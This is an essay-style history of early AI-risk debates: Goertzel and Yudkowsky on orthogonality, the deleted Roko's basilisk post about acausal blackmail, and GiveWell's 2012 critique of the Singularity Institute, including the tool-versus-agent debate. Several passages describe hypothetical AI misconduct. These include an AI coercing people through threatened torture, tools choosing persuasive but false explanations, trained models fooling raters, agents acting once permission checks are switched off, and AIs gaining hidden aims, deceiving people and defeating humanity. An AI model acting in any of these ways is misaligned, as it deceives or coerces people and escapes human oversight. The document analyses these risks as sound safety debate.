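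In a 2016 Econlib post, an economist answering Yudkowsky reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning. He thought "not automatically nice" was a flimsy reason for worry, since no group of people is automatically nice either. He argued that Yudkowsky's conclusion needed a stronger premise, that AIs have "a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice", which he found plausible, but only because many governments would build such AIs on purpose.

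Goertzel thinks designers have to work to make an AGI friendly. He wants them to make compassion one of its top-level goals and then raise it well. So he and Yudkowsky disagree about how hard it is to make an AGI friendly, and about whether its builders would find out in time that they had failed.

### The book and the debate

In 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In his reply, Goertzel accused them of treating beneficial AGI as impossible. A reader corrected him in the comments, noting that the book's claim covers superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current technologies". Goertzel had attacked a different claim in 2010, which was that AGI projects were at fault for having no proof of friendliness. The newer objection was that companies train their systems instead of designing them part by part, or in the reader's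 words, that they grow them rather than craft them.

Goertzel offered two new pieces of evidence that intelligence and good values go together: mammals are more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles, and people extend their compassion further than other mammals do. A Less Wrong reader had already raised a weakness in this comparison in 2010, suggesting that evolution had produced both intelligence and empathy in the same animals. Both traits are useful to social animals that raise their young, but nobody is developing AIs under those conditions.

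His second piece of evidence was that training can meaningfully influence how large language models behave. This is poor evidence against orthogonality. If training can make a model kinder, different training can presumably make it crueller, which is roughly what one would expect if the thesis were true. The evidence does count against anyone who thought that programmers could never get human values into a machine at all.

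In 2026 Goertzel debated these questions on *Doom Debates*, a podcast whose host, Shapira, is much more pessimistic. In the episode, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Shapira split the subject into three claims. Goertzel thought the first, that some possible AI combines extreme intelligence with terrible values, was probably true. He was less sure of the second, that such AIs make up a large share of the possible ones. The claim that mattered to him was the third, that people will actually build one. Earlier in the debate he had called the orthogonality thesis "a very dishonest and misleading idea", but he later accepted its literal content, so his complaint was about how people use it.

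Goertzel was less convincing about resources. Shapira argued that AIs will keep getting better at achieving goals, and that since everyone lives on the same planet, one agent's success may rule out another's. Goertzel called this "a very childish and irrelevant way to look at the universe". He said he could beat his five-year-old daughter and her friends at tag, but that winning at tag does not sum up his life. This doesn't answer Omohundro, though it may describe a superintelligence's interests well, because a superintelligence with no interest in competing with people could still take resources they need.

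Goertzel conceded a good deal on other points. He had tried and failed to convince himself that an AGI with nasty values would become compassionate as it grew more intelligent. He thought he had a mathematical argument that a compassionate AGI would stay compassionate while rewriting itself, provided it had enough computing power to simulate the effects of each change. He had no such argument for a system at roughly human level, and he considered the period between the first such system and superintelligence the most dangerous. He remarked that Yudkowsky's group had also found the theory easier for machines with almost unlimited computing power.

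His own experiments supported learning by practice, on a small scale. His team had built OmegaClaw, an agent that combines a language model with a separate memory and can rewrite its own code. It occasionally broke itself or completely misunderstood what its user wanted, so the team had it test each change on a copy of itself first. These failures did little harm and were easy to see, but a system that was hiding its aims would not fail so openly.

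Goertzel compared the larger task to bringing up children. Three of his five are adults, and they turned out to be "pretty nice people". A Less Wrong reader had anticipated the comparison in 2010, writing that what you can teach a mind depends on the mind. Even after years of care, a hungry tiger may bite off its handler's arm. Goertzel grants that children are born with the capacity for compassion and that engineers would have to build that capacity into an AGI.

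Two of his expectations also fit badly with his 2010 plan. He now thinks an AGI will become vastly more capable within six to twelve months of reaching human level, and perhaps within a week if it isn't cautious about altering itself. He also no longer expects a sensible world government to decide how fast to go, although his original plan ended with humanity choosing the next step together. He instead wants thousands or millions of people to build and govern AGI openly, so that no single group can impose its own narrow goals. Open development lets outsiders find mistakes, but it also gives early AGIs to the malicious people he worried about in 2010.

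### Why they split

Neither Goertzel nor the Singularity Institute disputed that AGI was possible and important. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), a debate by letter, begins with the two agreeing that involuntary death is bad, that the right technology can prevent it and that humanity is on a risky course.

Goertzel saw reason to hurry because people were dying every day and others were developing dangerous weapons and technologies that unaided human minds might be unable to manage. He answered the Holocaust comment with the slogan "You don't have to kill my grandma to avoid the Holocaust!"

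One Less Wrong reader put the world's deaths at 150,000 a day, or about 55 million a year. If AGI would prevent all of them, delaying it by a year would mean the deaths of about 0.8% of the roughly 6.9 billion people alive in 2010. For someone who counts only those people, the delay is justified if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. A far smaller reduction would be enough for someone who also counts everyone who might live in later centuries.

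People could accept this whole calculation and still disagree about how much a year of waiting would improve safety. Goertzel thought it would help very little, because nobody could work out the ethics of AGI without early AGIs to study, and other teams would not wait. Yudkowsky thought that only theory could make an AGI safe and that every project without it was likely to end in disaster, so building sooner would bring no benefit to weigh against waiting.

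Both Goertzel and the institute also had a stake in the answer. Goertzel pointed out that anyone who fully accepted the Scary Idea would have to stop building AGI and even stop publishing theories of how to build it. For him, that would have meant giving up his career. The institute raised money by warning of the danger.

In 2026, Shapira asked Goertzel whether he would speed up or slow down all AI research if he could. Goertzel said he would speed it up, since everyone's work would go faster and he expected to reach AGI before the big companies anyway. Yudkowsky had reasoned in much the same way until 2002.

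## The post Less Wrong deleted in July 2010

Three months before Goertzel published his essay, a Less Wrong user called Roko made a different criticism of the Singularity Institute. He argued that even the Friendly AI it hoped for might torture some of the people who had helped to create it. Yudkowsky deleted the post within hours and banned the subject, which made the idea famous as "Roko's basilisk".

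### What Roko proposed

RationalWiki, a site openly hostile to Less Wrong, has the fullest chronology in its article *Roko's basilisk*. On 22 July 2010 Roko wrote about donors who felt obliged to give the institute everything they could. Some had partners who threatened to leave them over the money. The next day, in "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", he proposed a solution for these donors.

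He first suggested that a superintelligence with good goals "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" but had kept some of their disposable income. Fear of punishment would make people give more, so the AI would arrive sooner and could save people who would otherwise have died. He called this unjust, but "oh-so-very utilitarian". He also thought the AI would be especially likely to punish people who had considered this argument, while people who had never heard of the problem would be safe.

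His solution relied on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. A donor would buy a lottery ticket after firmly resolving to give away any winnings. A version of the donor would win in some branch of reality, so the donor would have met the AI's demand for the price of a ticket. When a reader asked whether he was really doing this, Roko answered "sure". But lotteries pay out less than they take in, so an AI that cared about total donations across all the branches would prefer that the donor donate the price of the ticket directly.

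Roko concluded in the post that nobody should build such an AI, according to Less Wrong's own article on the episode, *Roko's basilisk*. Many later accounts instead present the post as an appeal for donations. Roko was criticizing "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's proposal that a Friendly AI should pursue, roughly, what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. He wanted to replace it with goals that could not lead an AI to threaten people who were trying to reduce existential risk.

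### How a future machine could threaten anyone

The argument grew out of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $10, and if both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays better whatever the other player does, so it is the rational choice under causal decision theory, the standard account of rational choice. Two identical copies of one program that followed this theory would therefore defect and get $1 each. But the copies must choose alike, so they can only get $10 each or $1 each. Under Yudkowsky's *timeless decision theory*, which takes such connections into account, they should cooperate. They need not communicate, and could run centuries apart. Less Wrong's users called this kind of arrangement "acausal trade", because neither side's choice causes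 the other's.

Roko saw that a threat might work in the same way. In LessWrong's version, Alice lives now and knows the exact program of Bob, who will exist later. Bob's program treats her well if she has left him a large sum of money and badly if she has not. Because Alice knows this, she has a reason to pay before Bob exists. According to RationalWiki, Stuart Armstrong had already described acausal blackmail on LessWrong that March, after Yudkowsky discussed it at one of the institute's workshops.

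Several things have to be true before Bob's threat applies to a reader of Less Wrong:

- Someone builds a superintelligence that wishes it had existed sooner and accepts torture as a means to that end.
- A person today can predict this AI so accurately that its real policy, and not just the person's imagination, influences what they do.
- The AI can work out from surviving records who foresaw it and how they responded.
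- It carries out the punishment even though the past can no longer change.
- If the person has died, the AI can simulate them closely, and they have reason to fear the simulation's pain as their own.
- No other AI is equally likely to punish them for obeying the first.

Some readers accepted the fifth assumption because they thought a sufficiently exact copy of a person *is* that person. The assumption matters less to anyone who expects to be alive when the AI arrives.

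### Why the threat fails

Commenters at the time disputed the fourth assumption. Once the AI exists, they argued, each person has either helped create it or not, and torturing those who didn't would use up resources without making it exist any sooner. Anyone who realises this therefore has nothing to fear. The objection is good but incomplete, because an AI that can keep a bargain even when it would gain more by breaking it might also carry out a threat.

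A toy example shows when such a commitment would be worth making. Suppose the AI gains 10 from a person's help and loses 1 by carrying out the punishment.

| The person | Result for an AI that punishes | Result for an AI that never punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the AI's policy and gives in to threats | 10 | 0 |
| Knows the AI's policy and refuses | −1 | 0 |
| Cannot know the policy and helps out of fear | 10 | 10 |
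| Cannot know the policy and does not help | −1 | 0 |

The AI gains from a policy of punishing people only in the first row. In the last two rows, the person cannot tell the two AIs apart and treats them alike, so punishment gains the AI nothing and may leave it worse off. Everyone now alive belongs in those two rows. Yudkowsky made this point on Reddit in 2014. He wrote that a blackmailing AI would much prefer that people believe its threat without it having to follow through, and that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to give it a reason to carry out the threat.

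The second row suggests that Alice should refuse Bob's threats even if she understands him perfectly, because he gains nothing by threatening her if he can foresee her refusal. But according to LessWrong, nobody has yet formally worked out how an agent could accept every good bargain of this kind and remain immune to blackmail.

The sixth assumption fails for the same reason as Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as believers because the possible reward is infinite and what they give up is finite. Critics reply that a different god might punish people for believing on those grounds. Similarly, a different AI might punish people for having donated. According to RationalWiki, Yudkowsky mentioned such an opposing AI in the original discussion, and Roko accepted the comparison with Pascal in 2020.

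Some months after the deletion, Roko put the probability of harm at about 1 in 500, which looks far too high. Even if each of the six assumptions had a 1 in 3 chance of being true given the others, all six would have only a 1 in 729 chance of being true together, and several deserve much lower odds than 1 in 3.

### Yudkowsky's reply and the ban

Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot. Writing partly in capitals, he told readers not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail them, because enough detail would give the superintelligences a motive to follow through. "You have to be really clever to come up with a genuinely dangerous thought," he wrote, and he was disheartened that people so clever could not keep quiet about it.

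He then deleted the post and all the comments. About four hours after Roko had posted, Yudkowsky left a notice, which the anthropologist Beth Singler reproduces in *Don't read this post* (2016). He wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", and he considered this sufficient reason to remove it even if everything in it was false, "which is hopefully the case". He did not ban Roko, who deleted all his posts and comments and left the site. The ban on the subject lasted until October 2015, although moderators sometimes let readers discuss the press coverage.

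Yudkowsky later explained on Reddit that it had never occurred to him that Roko's scenario might be correct. He was shocked that someone who believed he had found an idea that could get people tortured had promptly published it. He also feared that somebody might fix the argument, and he saw no benefit to readers to justify the risk. He admitted that yelling at Roko had been very foolish, and he has called the deletion "a huge mistake".

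His words from 2010 support most of this explanation. In his first reply he already told readers to ignore all acausal blackmail, and he doubted that anyone knew enough to be at risk. But he also wrote that Roko had potentially given superintelligences "an increased motive to do extremely evil things". So he rejected Roko's scenario but took the general kind of threat seriously, and his angry reply in capitals did not make that distinction clear.

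### How many people it frightened

Nobody counted how many readers the post upset. Roko gave the most specific case, writing that the idea had worried one person at the institute "to the point of having terrible nightmares". IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk* attributes the sentence to Yudkowsky, but he was quoting Roko at the top of his reply. Roko's account is second-hand and does not name the person. It shows that the idea could frighten someone close to the subject, but it is not evidence that publishing the idea caused harm, because the nightmares came before the post.

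Roko was distressed too, and wrote that he wished he had never learned any of these ideas. RationalWiki's editors say that worried Less Wrong readers emailed them for help, but do not say how many. The editors were critics of the site and may have played up these messages, but it is plausible that they received some, since readers could not discuss the subject on Less Wrong.

In a 2016 survey of the site's readers and former readers, 142 of 1,606 people said that the basilisk had caused them some anxiety. Another 189 said the same but added that they worried about everything. The anxiety was usually brief. Of the 1,518 people who answered a question about the longest time they had spent worrying, only 93 chose a day or more, including eight who chose more than a month. The answers are not quite consistent, because 804 people reported some period of worry, more than twice as many as had reported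 any anxiety. Some presumably counted time they had spent just thinking about the idea. The survey also took place six years after the deletion. By then many respondents had read in the press that the idea was terrifying, and anyone who had left the community in distress in 2010 was unlikely to take part.

### How the ban spread the idea

A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added a passage to RationalWiki's article on Less Wrong, saying that Less Wrong had to censor an idea because it was so horrible. "Yes they really do believe that," the editor assured readers. The evidence for this was Yudkowsky's reaction. Less Wrong's users, most of whom had rejected the argument, could not discuss it on their own site to correct the record, so RationalWiki remained the main source on it for several years.

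In 2014 the online magazine Slate called the basilisk "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", and the web comic xkcd mentioned it. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* says Musk met the musician Grimes through the basilisk.

The ban also hurt the people it was supposed to protect. According to RationalWiki, the deleted discussions were mostly counterarguments, so frightened readers could still read about the threat elsewhere but had trouble finding reasons to dismiss it.

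One user tried to end the censorship by blackmail, threatening to email right-wing bloggers each time moderators deleted a post. The user hoped the emails would lead to harmful regulation that made a global catastrophe very slightly more likely. Yudkowsky did not give in, which was also how he had advised readers to respond to blackmail by a superintelligence. Unlike Roko's AI, this blackmailer already existed and could see whether the threat was working.

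### Ideas that people should not publish

The word "basilisk" comes from David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT", in which an image destroys the mind of anyone who sees it and vandals spray it on walls. A reader of Roko's post noticed the resemblance. Yudkowsky used the same story to defend deleting the post, since its heroes are those who try to clean the walls. The general term for knowledge that can do harm is *information hazard*.

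There is a good case for keeping some information private. Instructions for making a dangerous weapon help few readers and could lead to many deaths, and nobody can reliably withdraw them once they are online. If publishing an idea has no benefit, even a tiny chance of harm is reason enough not to publish it.

But Roko's post could have helped the institute's supporters. If he was right, the institute was planning a machine that would torture them, and they needed to know. He could have raised the problem privately with the staff, the obvious course for someone who believed that reading the argument was dangerous. The donors would then have had to trust the staff they were funding to judge a criticism of the staff's own plan, though.

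Yudkowsky's rule also makes mistakes hard to correct. He thought experts should not even explain why a hazardous idea fails, in case someone repairs it. If moderators follow that rule, readers cannot tell whether a deletion protects them or just the moderator's opinions. That is a serious drawback for a site that exists to improve people's reasoning through open argument, and such a speculative danger was a weak reason to accept it.

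Ignoring the post might have worked better than trying to suppress it. Nick Bostrom wrote in a paper on information hazards that in many cases "the best response is no response", and Less Wrong's readers usually voted down strange posts and forgot them. One famous failure doesn't show that suppression usually fails, because few people hear of the successes. But this attempt was unlikely to work, since the post had been public for hours and its most prominent reader had just announced that it was dangerous.

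### Singler's religious reading

*Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2017) treats the episode as "implicit religion", meaning religious patterns in something that people regard as secular. Singler sets aside whether Roko's argument was valid and looks at its religious features: the AI has great power, judges people by how much they gave, and may punish them after death, while people who have never heard of it are safe. She notes that these patterns appeared in a community that openly derided religion and presented rationality as its opposite, and she is especially interested in how its members draw the line between the religious and the secular.

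Her summary exaggerates a real likeness. She treats "the Singularity" as the name of an inevitable AI, but on Less Wrong the word meant an event. Roko wrote only that an AI "may" have committed itself to punishing people, and he wanted to prevent its creation, which a worshipper would be unlikely to want.

Rationalists answer that critics mistake an argument someone once posted for a creed. According to LessWrong, outsiders who claim its users feared the basilisk cite no evidence except the moderation. This is a strong reply to anyone who calls the basilisk an article of faith, but it only partly answers Singler, because people can reject a story and still draw on religious ideas when they tell it or argue about it. Her reading also has a weakness, because if denying that the episode was religious counts as drawing the line she describes, rationalists' denials can only support her.

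## GiveWell's 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who had worked at a hedge fund before co-founding the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explaining why GiveWell would not recommend the institute to donors. He expected the institute's work to have no effect on the risk of human extinction, and thought that if it had any, it would increase the risk. Less Wrong's readers warmly welcomed the long critique, although the site's moderators were still deleting posts about the basilisk at the time.

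In June 2010 Holden Karnofsky had written on GiveWell's blog that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion. He already doubted that the institute was a good place to donate, but he planned to attend that summer's summit and learn more. By 2012 he had read most of the Sequences and the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate, interviewed the institute's staff and argued at length with Jaan Tallinn. He promised to read up to 50,000 words of official replies. The institute designated three, which came to 13,940 words according to a comment on *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*.

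### Objections to the argument

Karnofsky took the institute's case to be that an unstoppable AGI might arrive within 20 to 100 years, so somebody had to work out beforehand how to give it a Friendly utility function. He thought switching on an AGI designed this way would itself be extremely dangerous. Even if a team had a formal argument that its design was safe, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked it, he put the chance of disaster above 90 percent. The proof might contain a mistake or use the wrong definition of safety, as often happens with proofs in cryptography. The programmers might also define exactly what they wanted and fail to foresee that it would be catastrophic. Even with the right goals, the machine might have a mistaken picture of the world. He argued that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them.

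Muehlhauser replied that the institute had always called Friendly AI very hard. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could know in advance that so many capable people would miss something, since human values are complicated but not infinitely so. Karnofsky admitted he had no tight argument for his figure. But operating systems are finitely complicated too, and their programmers never find all the bugs. By the institute's own reasoning, one small error could kill everybody, so the institute needed a positive reason to expect almost no errors.

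Karnofsky also doubted that AI would arrive in the form the institute expected. He thought specialised programs might change the world so much before any AGI existed that earlier theories would become useless. The year before, Tallinn and Karnofsky (2011) had discussed "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AGI down if it behaved abnormally. Tallinn wanted more research on such tools but granted that their value was hard to assess so early. Karnofsky compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use.

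He also suspected that programmers might be unable to separate intelligence from friendliness. His example was Apple's assistant Siri, whose makers could judge how intelligent it was only by how helpful it was. He thought there was a more than 90 percent chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless. The remark about Siri anticipated how companies now train chatbots, by having people rate answers and adjusting the model to produce more of the kind they like. But this training rewards answers that *seem* good, and raters are easiest to fool on subjects they don't understand.

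Taken literally, these numbers did not show that donors should stay away. If the theory had a 10 percent chance of being relevant and a 10 percent chance of working, donors would be buying a 1 percent chance of saving humanity, an extraordinary bargain. Karnofsky's figures put both chances below 10 percent, but not necessarily far below. To argue that the institute could do harm, he had to point to a safer approach that it was neglecting.

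### Tools and agents

His alternative was modeled on Google Maps. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes it can ask for another. The program has no goal that it could advance by deceiving the driver.

Karnofsky called a program of this kind a *tool*. Both a tool and an *agent* calculate which action would best achieve some aim, given the available data. A tool then shows people that action, its likely effects and the alternatives, while an agent carries the action out. As long as programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can leave out the instruction to act.

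He distinguished this from an "Oracle", a superintelligence that people confine and use only to answer questions. In the discussions he had read, the Oracle had goals of its own, so its keepers had to worry that it would trick them. A tool AGI would have no such goals. If it needed more data, it could explain what to collect and why. It could also help people design a Friendly agent and test the design before anybody built it, which might make all previous work on friendliness unnecessary.

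Karnofsky thought people should picture AGI as a tool by default, because nearly all existing software worked that way. He objected that the institute had published almost nothing on why an AGI would have to be an agent. People often referred him to Omohundro's paper on AI drives, but Omohundro defined an AI from the outset as a system with goals.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered that a tool was much harder to build safely than the word suggested. Even a route planner cannot examine every route, and a general planner would have to find good plans among vastly more possibilities. He gave the example of Rubik's Cube, for which researchers needed about 15 years to prove that some positions take at least 20 moves to solve, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. A machine that did better than human researchers would have to do original research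 and write new programs, which is far more than Google Maps does.

The second step is also difficult. Suppose a tool recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. Nobody can confirm this by reading the sequence. If the programmers then design the tool to prefer explanations that people understand and accept, it will select explanations for their effect on the reader, and the most persuasive one may be false. So the programmers again have to specify exactly what they want, which was the original problem of Friendly AI.

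Karnofsky replied that software companies had often built displays that showed the reasons for a program's recommendations. Yudkowsky pointed to the program that won the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films customers would like. It blended 107 algorithms, and finding out why it had recommended a film would be considerably harder than finding out why a program had recommended a route. Yudkowsky has been right about this so far. Engineers can inspect every number inside a large language model and still only partly understand why it gave a particular answer.

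Yudkowsky also defended the institute against the charge of negligence. Minsky, Good, Vinge and Norvig had all thought about the future of AI without proposing tool AI as the obvious solution, and he argued that the institute could not be expected to have answered every idea that seemed obvious to somebody. This was a fair defence, but it did not address whether the idea was good. He concluded that the world needed full-time specialists who could judge which designs were safe. His examples do show a need for expertise, but Karnofsky had also asked the separate question of whether the institute had it.

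### How tools turn into agents

In the same reply, Yudkowsky noted how much software acts without human approval. A car adjusts its fuel mixture, and trading programs place orders within microseconds, because waiting for a person to approve each action would not be worth it. A systems administrator wrote in the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that he would write a program to answer a question and, once it did so reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible. He had learned how to stop such programs from making a mess only through long experience and many errors.

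The essayist Gwern Branwen later developed this into a general argument that agents will outcompete tools. Suppose a job takes 500 steps and a program needs two seconds for each. The program alone finishes in about 17 minutes. If a person spends 30 seconds checking every step, the job takes more than four hours longer, and the person can do little else meanwhile. An agent can also choose its own experiments and learn from the results, so it may become more capable than a tool as well as being faster.

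Karnofsky had considered that people might build agents to get ahead of rivals. He argued that anyone greedy and shortsighted enough to do so would also ignore theories of friendliness, so the remedy was security measures to stop them. He did not seem to expect ordinary companies to build agents for customers who found them convenient.

The first widely used general-purpose AI systems were chatbots that answered questions, much as Karnofsky had predicted. They were useful without rewriting their own code, and people could study them before anything more powerful existed. But they were mainly tools for only a short time. In 2025 and 2026 companies deployed agents that write programs, run them, look at the results and try again.

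Developers can turn a chatbot into a simple agent by connecting the language model to a program that carries out its instructions and returns the results. Calculating and acting are therefore separate, as Karnofsky said, but the separation protects people only while they choose to keep it. Many coding agents ask for permission before running a command, which is close to his tool mode, and many let users turn this check off. An agent running without it can act on a misunderstanding before anyone has read its plan.

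Yudkowsky was right about the pressure to remove people from the process, but these agents only partly fit his picture of AGI. Their behaviour comes from training on human text and from rewards for completing tasks, not from a utility function that someone wrote. Researchers still disagree about how far this training gives them stable goals of their own.

### Why Karnofsky distrusted tiny chances

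Supporters often told Karnofsky that the institute deserved money even if its arguments were weak and its staff unimpressive, since a tiny chance of saving humanity was worth so much. Salamon's argument to Mike Blume about a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving billions had a similar form. Karnofsky considered the supporters' version a case of "Pascal's Mugging". In this thought experiment, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic to harm an unimaginable number of people if he doesn't get it. However unlikely the threat is, the stranger can always name a number so large that paying seems the better choice.

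Karnofsky had set out his answer in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). Most people would trust a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging 5, because three reviews are weak evidence. The website BeerAdvocate dealt with this problem by, in effect, giving every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average, 3.66. The same adjustment would give the first restaurant a score of about 4.70 and the second about 3.97.

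Charities don't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky used a more general method. A donor starts with a *prior*, a belief about how much good such actions usually do, and combines it with the new estimate. Each counts in proportion to its reliability, which is 1 divided by its variance. (The variance is the square of the standard deviation, the typical size of an error.) Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for him:

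adjusted value = (prior ÷ its variance + estimate ÷ its variance) ÷ (1 ÷ prior's variance + 1 ÷ estimate's variance)

Suppose a donor expects a donation to do 1 unit of good, with a variance of 1. Someone then estimates that a particular charity would do 1,000 units, but the estimate could easily be wrong by 1,000, so its variance is 1,000,000. The adjusted value is

(1 + 0.001) ÷ (1 + 0.000001) ≈ 1.001

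The spectacular estimate has raised the donor's expectation by about a tenth of one percent. A more reliable estimate of the same size would count for much more:

| Typical error in the estimate of 1,000 | Variance | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 500.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1.10 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1.001 |

If the typical error always grows with the claim, bigger promises eventually carry less weight, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number. With a prior of 0, a claim of 10 units with a typical error of 10 leads to an estimate of about 0.1, while a claim of 1,000 with a typical error of 1,000 leads to an estimate of only 0.001.

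The weak point is Karnofsky's use of a bell curve for the prior, which treats extreme values as practically impossible. In the example, the chance that a donation really does 1,000 units of good would be a decimal point followed by about 217,000 zeros. No donor's experience could justify such certainty. If instead one donation in 1,000 really does 1,000 units of good and the rest follow the bell curve, the average is about 2 before anyone makes an estimate, and the same unreliable estimate raises it to about 2.6. That is still far below 1,000, but the estimate now makes a noticeable difference. For this reason, critics on Less Wrong objected that the method did not really solve Pascal's Mugging. Karnofsky trusted his intuitions more than the formula.

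His rule also allowed acting on some small probabilities. Nick Beckstead, who later worked for him, pointed out in 2010 that one vote has perhaps a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an American presidential election, yet voting is not a case of Pascal's Mugging. Karnofsky agreed, and would pay to prevent a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he had high confidence in the figures. He objected to acting on a probability when he had no idea what it was and could say only that his brain was unable to assign one low enough.

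The institute's leaders mostly shared Karnofsky's conclusion. Vassar and Yudkowsky also rejected the argument from a tiny chance, because they thought the danger was large and the institute's help substantial, but many of their supporters did not reject it. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that for some time he had seen Pascal's Mugging as his main disagreement with most of the people he met.

### The organisation's record

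Karnofsky also criticised the institute as an organisation, since a charity can be poor even if its cause is good. Given how much was at stake, he thought a well-argued case should have attracted more impressive endorsements. People had mentioned Thiel and Kurzweil to him, but he had watched both speak at the summit, and neither seemed to agree with the institute about friendliness. Thiel wanted faster innovation, and Kurzweil hoped that openness and strong institutions would provide safety.

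He also saw little sign that the staff were unusually rational, although they were preparing to teach rationality. He had enjoyed the Sequences and disagreed with very little in them, but he compared them to good essays about basketball, which don't show that the writer can play. As evidence, he wanted to see successful businesses, major prizes or clear innovations. He worried that people who believed in their own superior reasoning would blame their critics' irrationality instead of improving their arguments. The institute published little for its size, and its staff seemed to spend more time on blog posts and rationality training than on the theory of Friendly AI.

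Karnofsky's most concrete complaint was about a theft. In 2009 someone stole $118,803 from the institute, about 22 percent of that year's budget of $541,080. Karnofsky called this a major failure of hiring or internal controls, and could find no satisfactory public explanation. In the comments on *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, one participant in the board's discussion wrote that the board had expected to suffer for reporting the theft but did so anyway, partly because unreported embezzlers often move from one charity to the next.

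Less Wrong's readers disagreed about how new these criticisms were. One commenter on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute critique* thought they had circulated on the site for a long time, and that everyone should already know not to donate. Another, who read the site mainly for its cognitive science and philosophy, had often heard the opposite there and found Karnofsky very persuasive.

### What the institute changed

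Muehlhauser saw the critique before Karnofsky posted it, and told him that the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or incorrect but not yet clearly answered in writing. As the new executive director, Muehlhauser had less reason than a founder to defend the past. When he took over, he had telephoned the institute's advisers, and most of them told him, "Nobody from SingInst has ever asked me for advice before!" He got some of his best ideas from *Nonprofit Kit for Dummies*.

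Yudkowsky was just as frank, and admitted he had known for years that he could not run the organisation. He had hoped to find others to do it while he worked on theory and wrote the Sequences. Commenters on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* drew different lessons from these admissions. One asked whether people who had ignored basic books on management might also be ignoring basic knowledge when they disagreed with mainstream AI researchers. Another, who had worked with several volunteer organisations, replied that charities commonly take years to become professional and that the people involved always feel stupid afterwards. This was probably true of charities, but it did not address the first commenter's concern about the disagreement with AI researchers.

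Many of the reforms predated Karnofsky's critique, so they cannot be credited to it. Muehlhauser and the development director, Louie Helm, had joined the staff in September 2011. By May 2012 the institute had published a strategic plan, begun to issue monthly reports, and consolidated its bank accounts, which three or four people now checked regularly. Muehlhauser was looking for a bookkeeper so that an outside accountant could eventually audit the books. He had also written several introductions to the institute's arguments, including a paper with Salamon, though Karnofsky found that the paper still assumed an AGI would be an agent.

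Karnofsky replied to Muehlhauser that the broader an organisation's mission, the more impressive it had to be, because donors could not easily measure its results. Over the following months the institute narrowed its mission. It left rationality training to CFAR, sold the summit and turned to mathematical research. Early in 2013 it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records how MIRI's staff divided the work that October. Yudkowsky's next task was to describe a set of open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible. Muehlhauser, Helm and a third colleague handled administration and organised workshops. Paul Christiano was developing a result, from the November 2012 workshop, on how a mathematical system can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities.

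This gave the institute some of the feedback that Karnofsky had found missing, since outsiders can check a proof. It did not answer his objection to theories that nobody could test on a working system. If anything, the institute now relied more on the kind of research he expected to become irrelevant.

### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Even in 2012, Karnofsky had called reducing extinction risks a promising field for donors. He advised people who cared about it to save their money in a fund until better organisations appeared, and he planned to investigate the field himself. In Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky's *Conversation on existential risk* (January 2014), he said he was interested in global catastrophic risks more generally, and thought this was better than focusing on existential risks alone.

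That year GiveWell's department for unusual causes became the Open Philanthropy Project, now called Coefficient Giving. Its main funders were Cari Tuna, who had commented on a draft of the critique, and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The project could therefore spend far more on AI risk than the institute had ever raised.

In 2016 Karnofsky made the risks of advanced AI a priority of the Open Philanthropy Project. He gave at least a 10 percent chance that within 20 years AI would change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution. This was consistent with his earlier rule against relying on tiny probabilities, because he now thought the probability was large. He could also point to more of the outside support he had asked for, since many AI researchers had signed a 2015 open letter calling for research on making AI safe and beneficial.

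Open Philanthropy gave about $5.5 million that year to a new centre at Berkeley led by Stuart Russell. It gave MIRI $500,000, although it stated that it had strong reservations about MIRI's technical research. In 2017, after an outside expert had praised one of MIRI's results, it gave MIRI a further $3.75 million over three years. In the same year it committed $30 million, 60 times MIRI's first grant, to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky.

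These grants show that Karnofsky had given up his strongest claim, that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would very probably be irrelevant. He also stopped treating tools as the natural form of AGI. In 2022 essays, he argued that companies which train AIs by trial and error may unintentionally give them aims of their own, and that such AIs might deceive people and even defeat humanity. Omohundro and Yudkowsky had made similar arguments, but Karnofsky based his on how companies actually train their systems.

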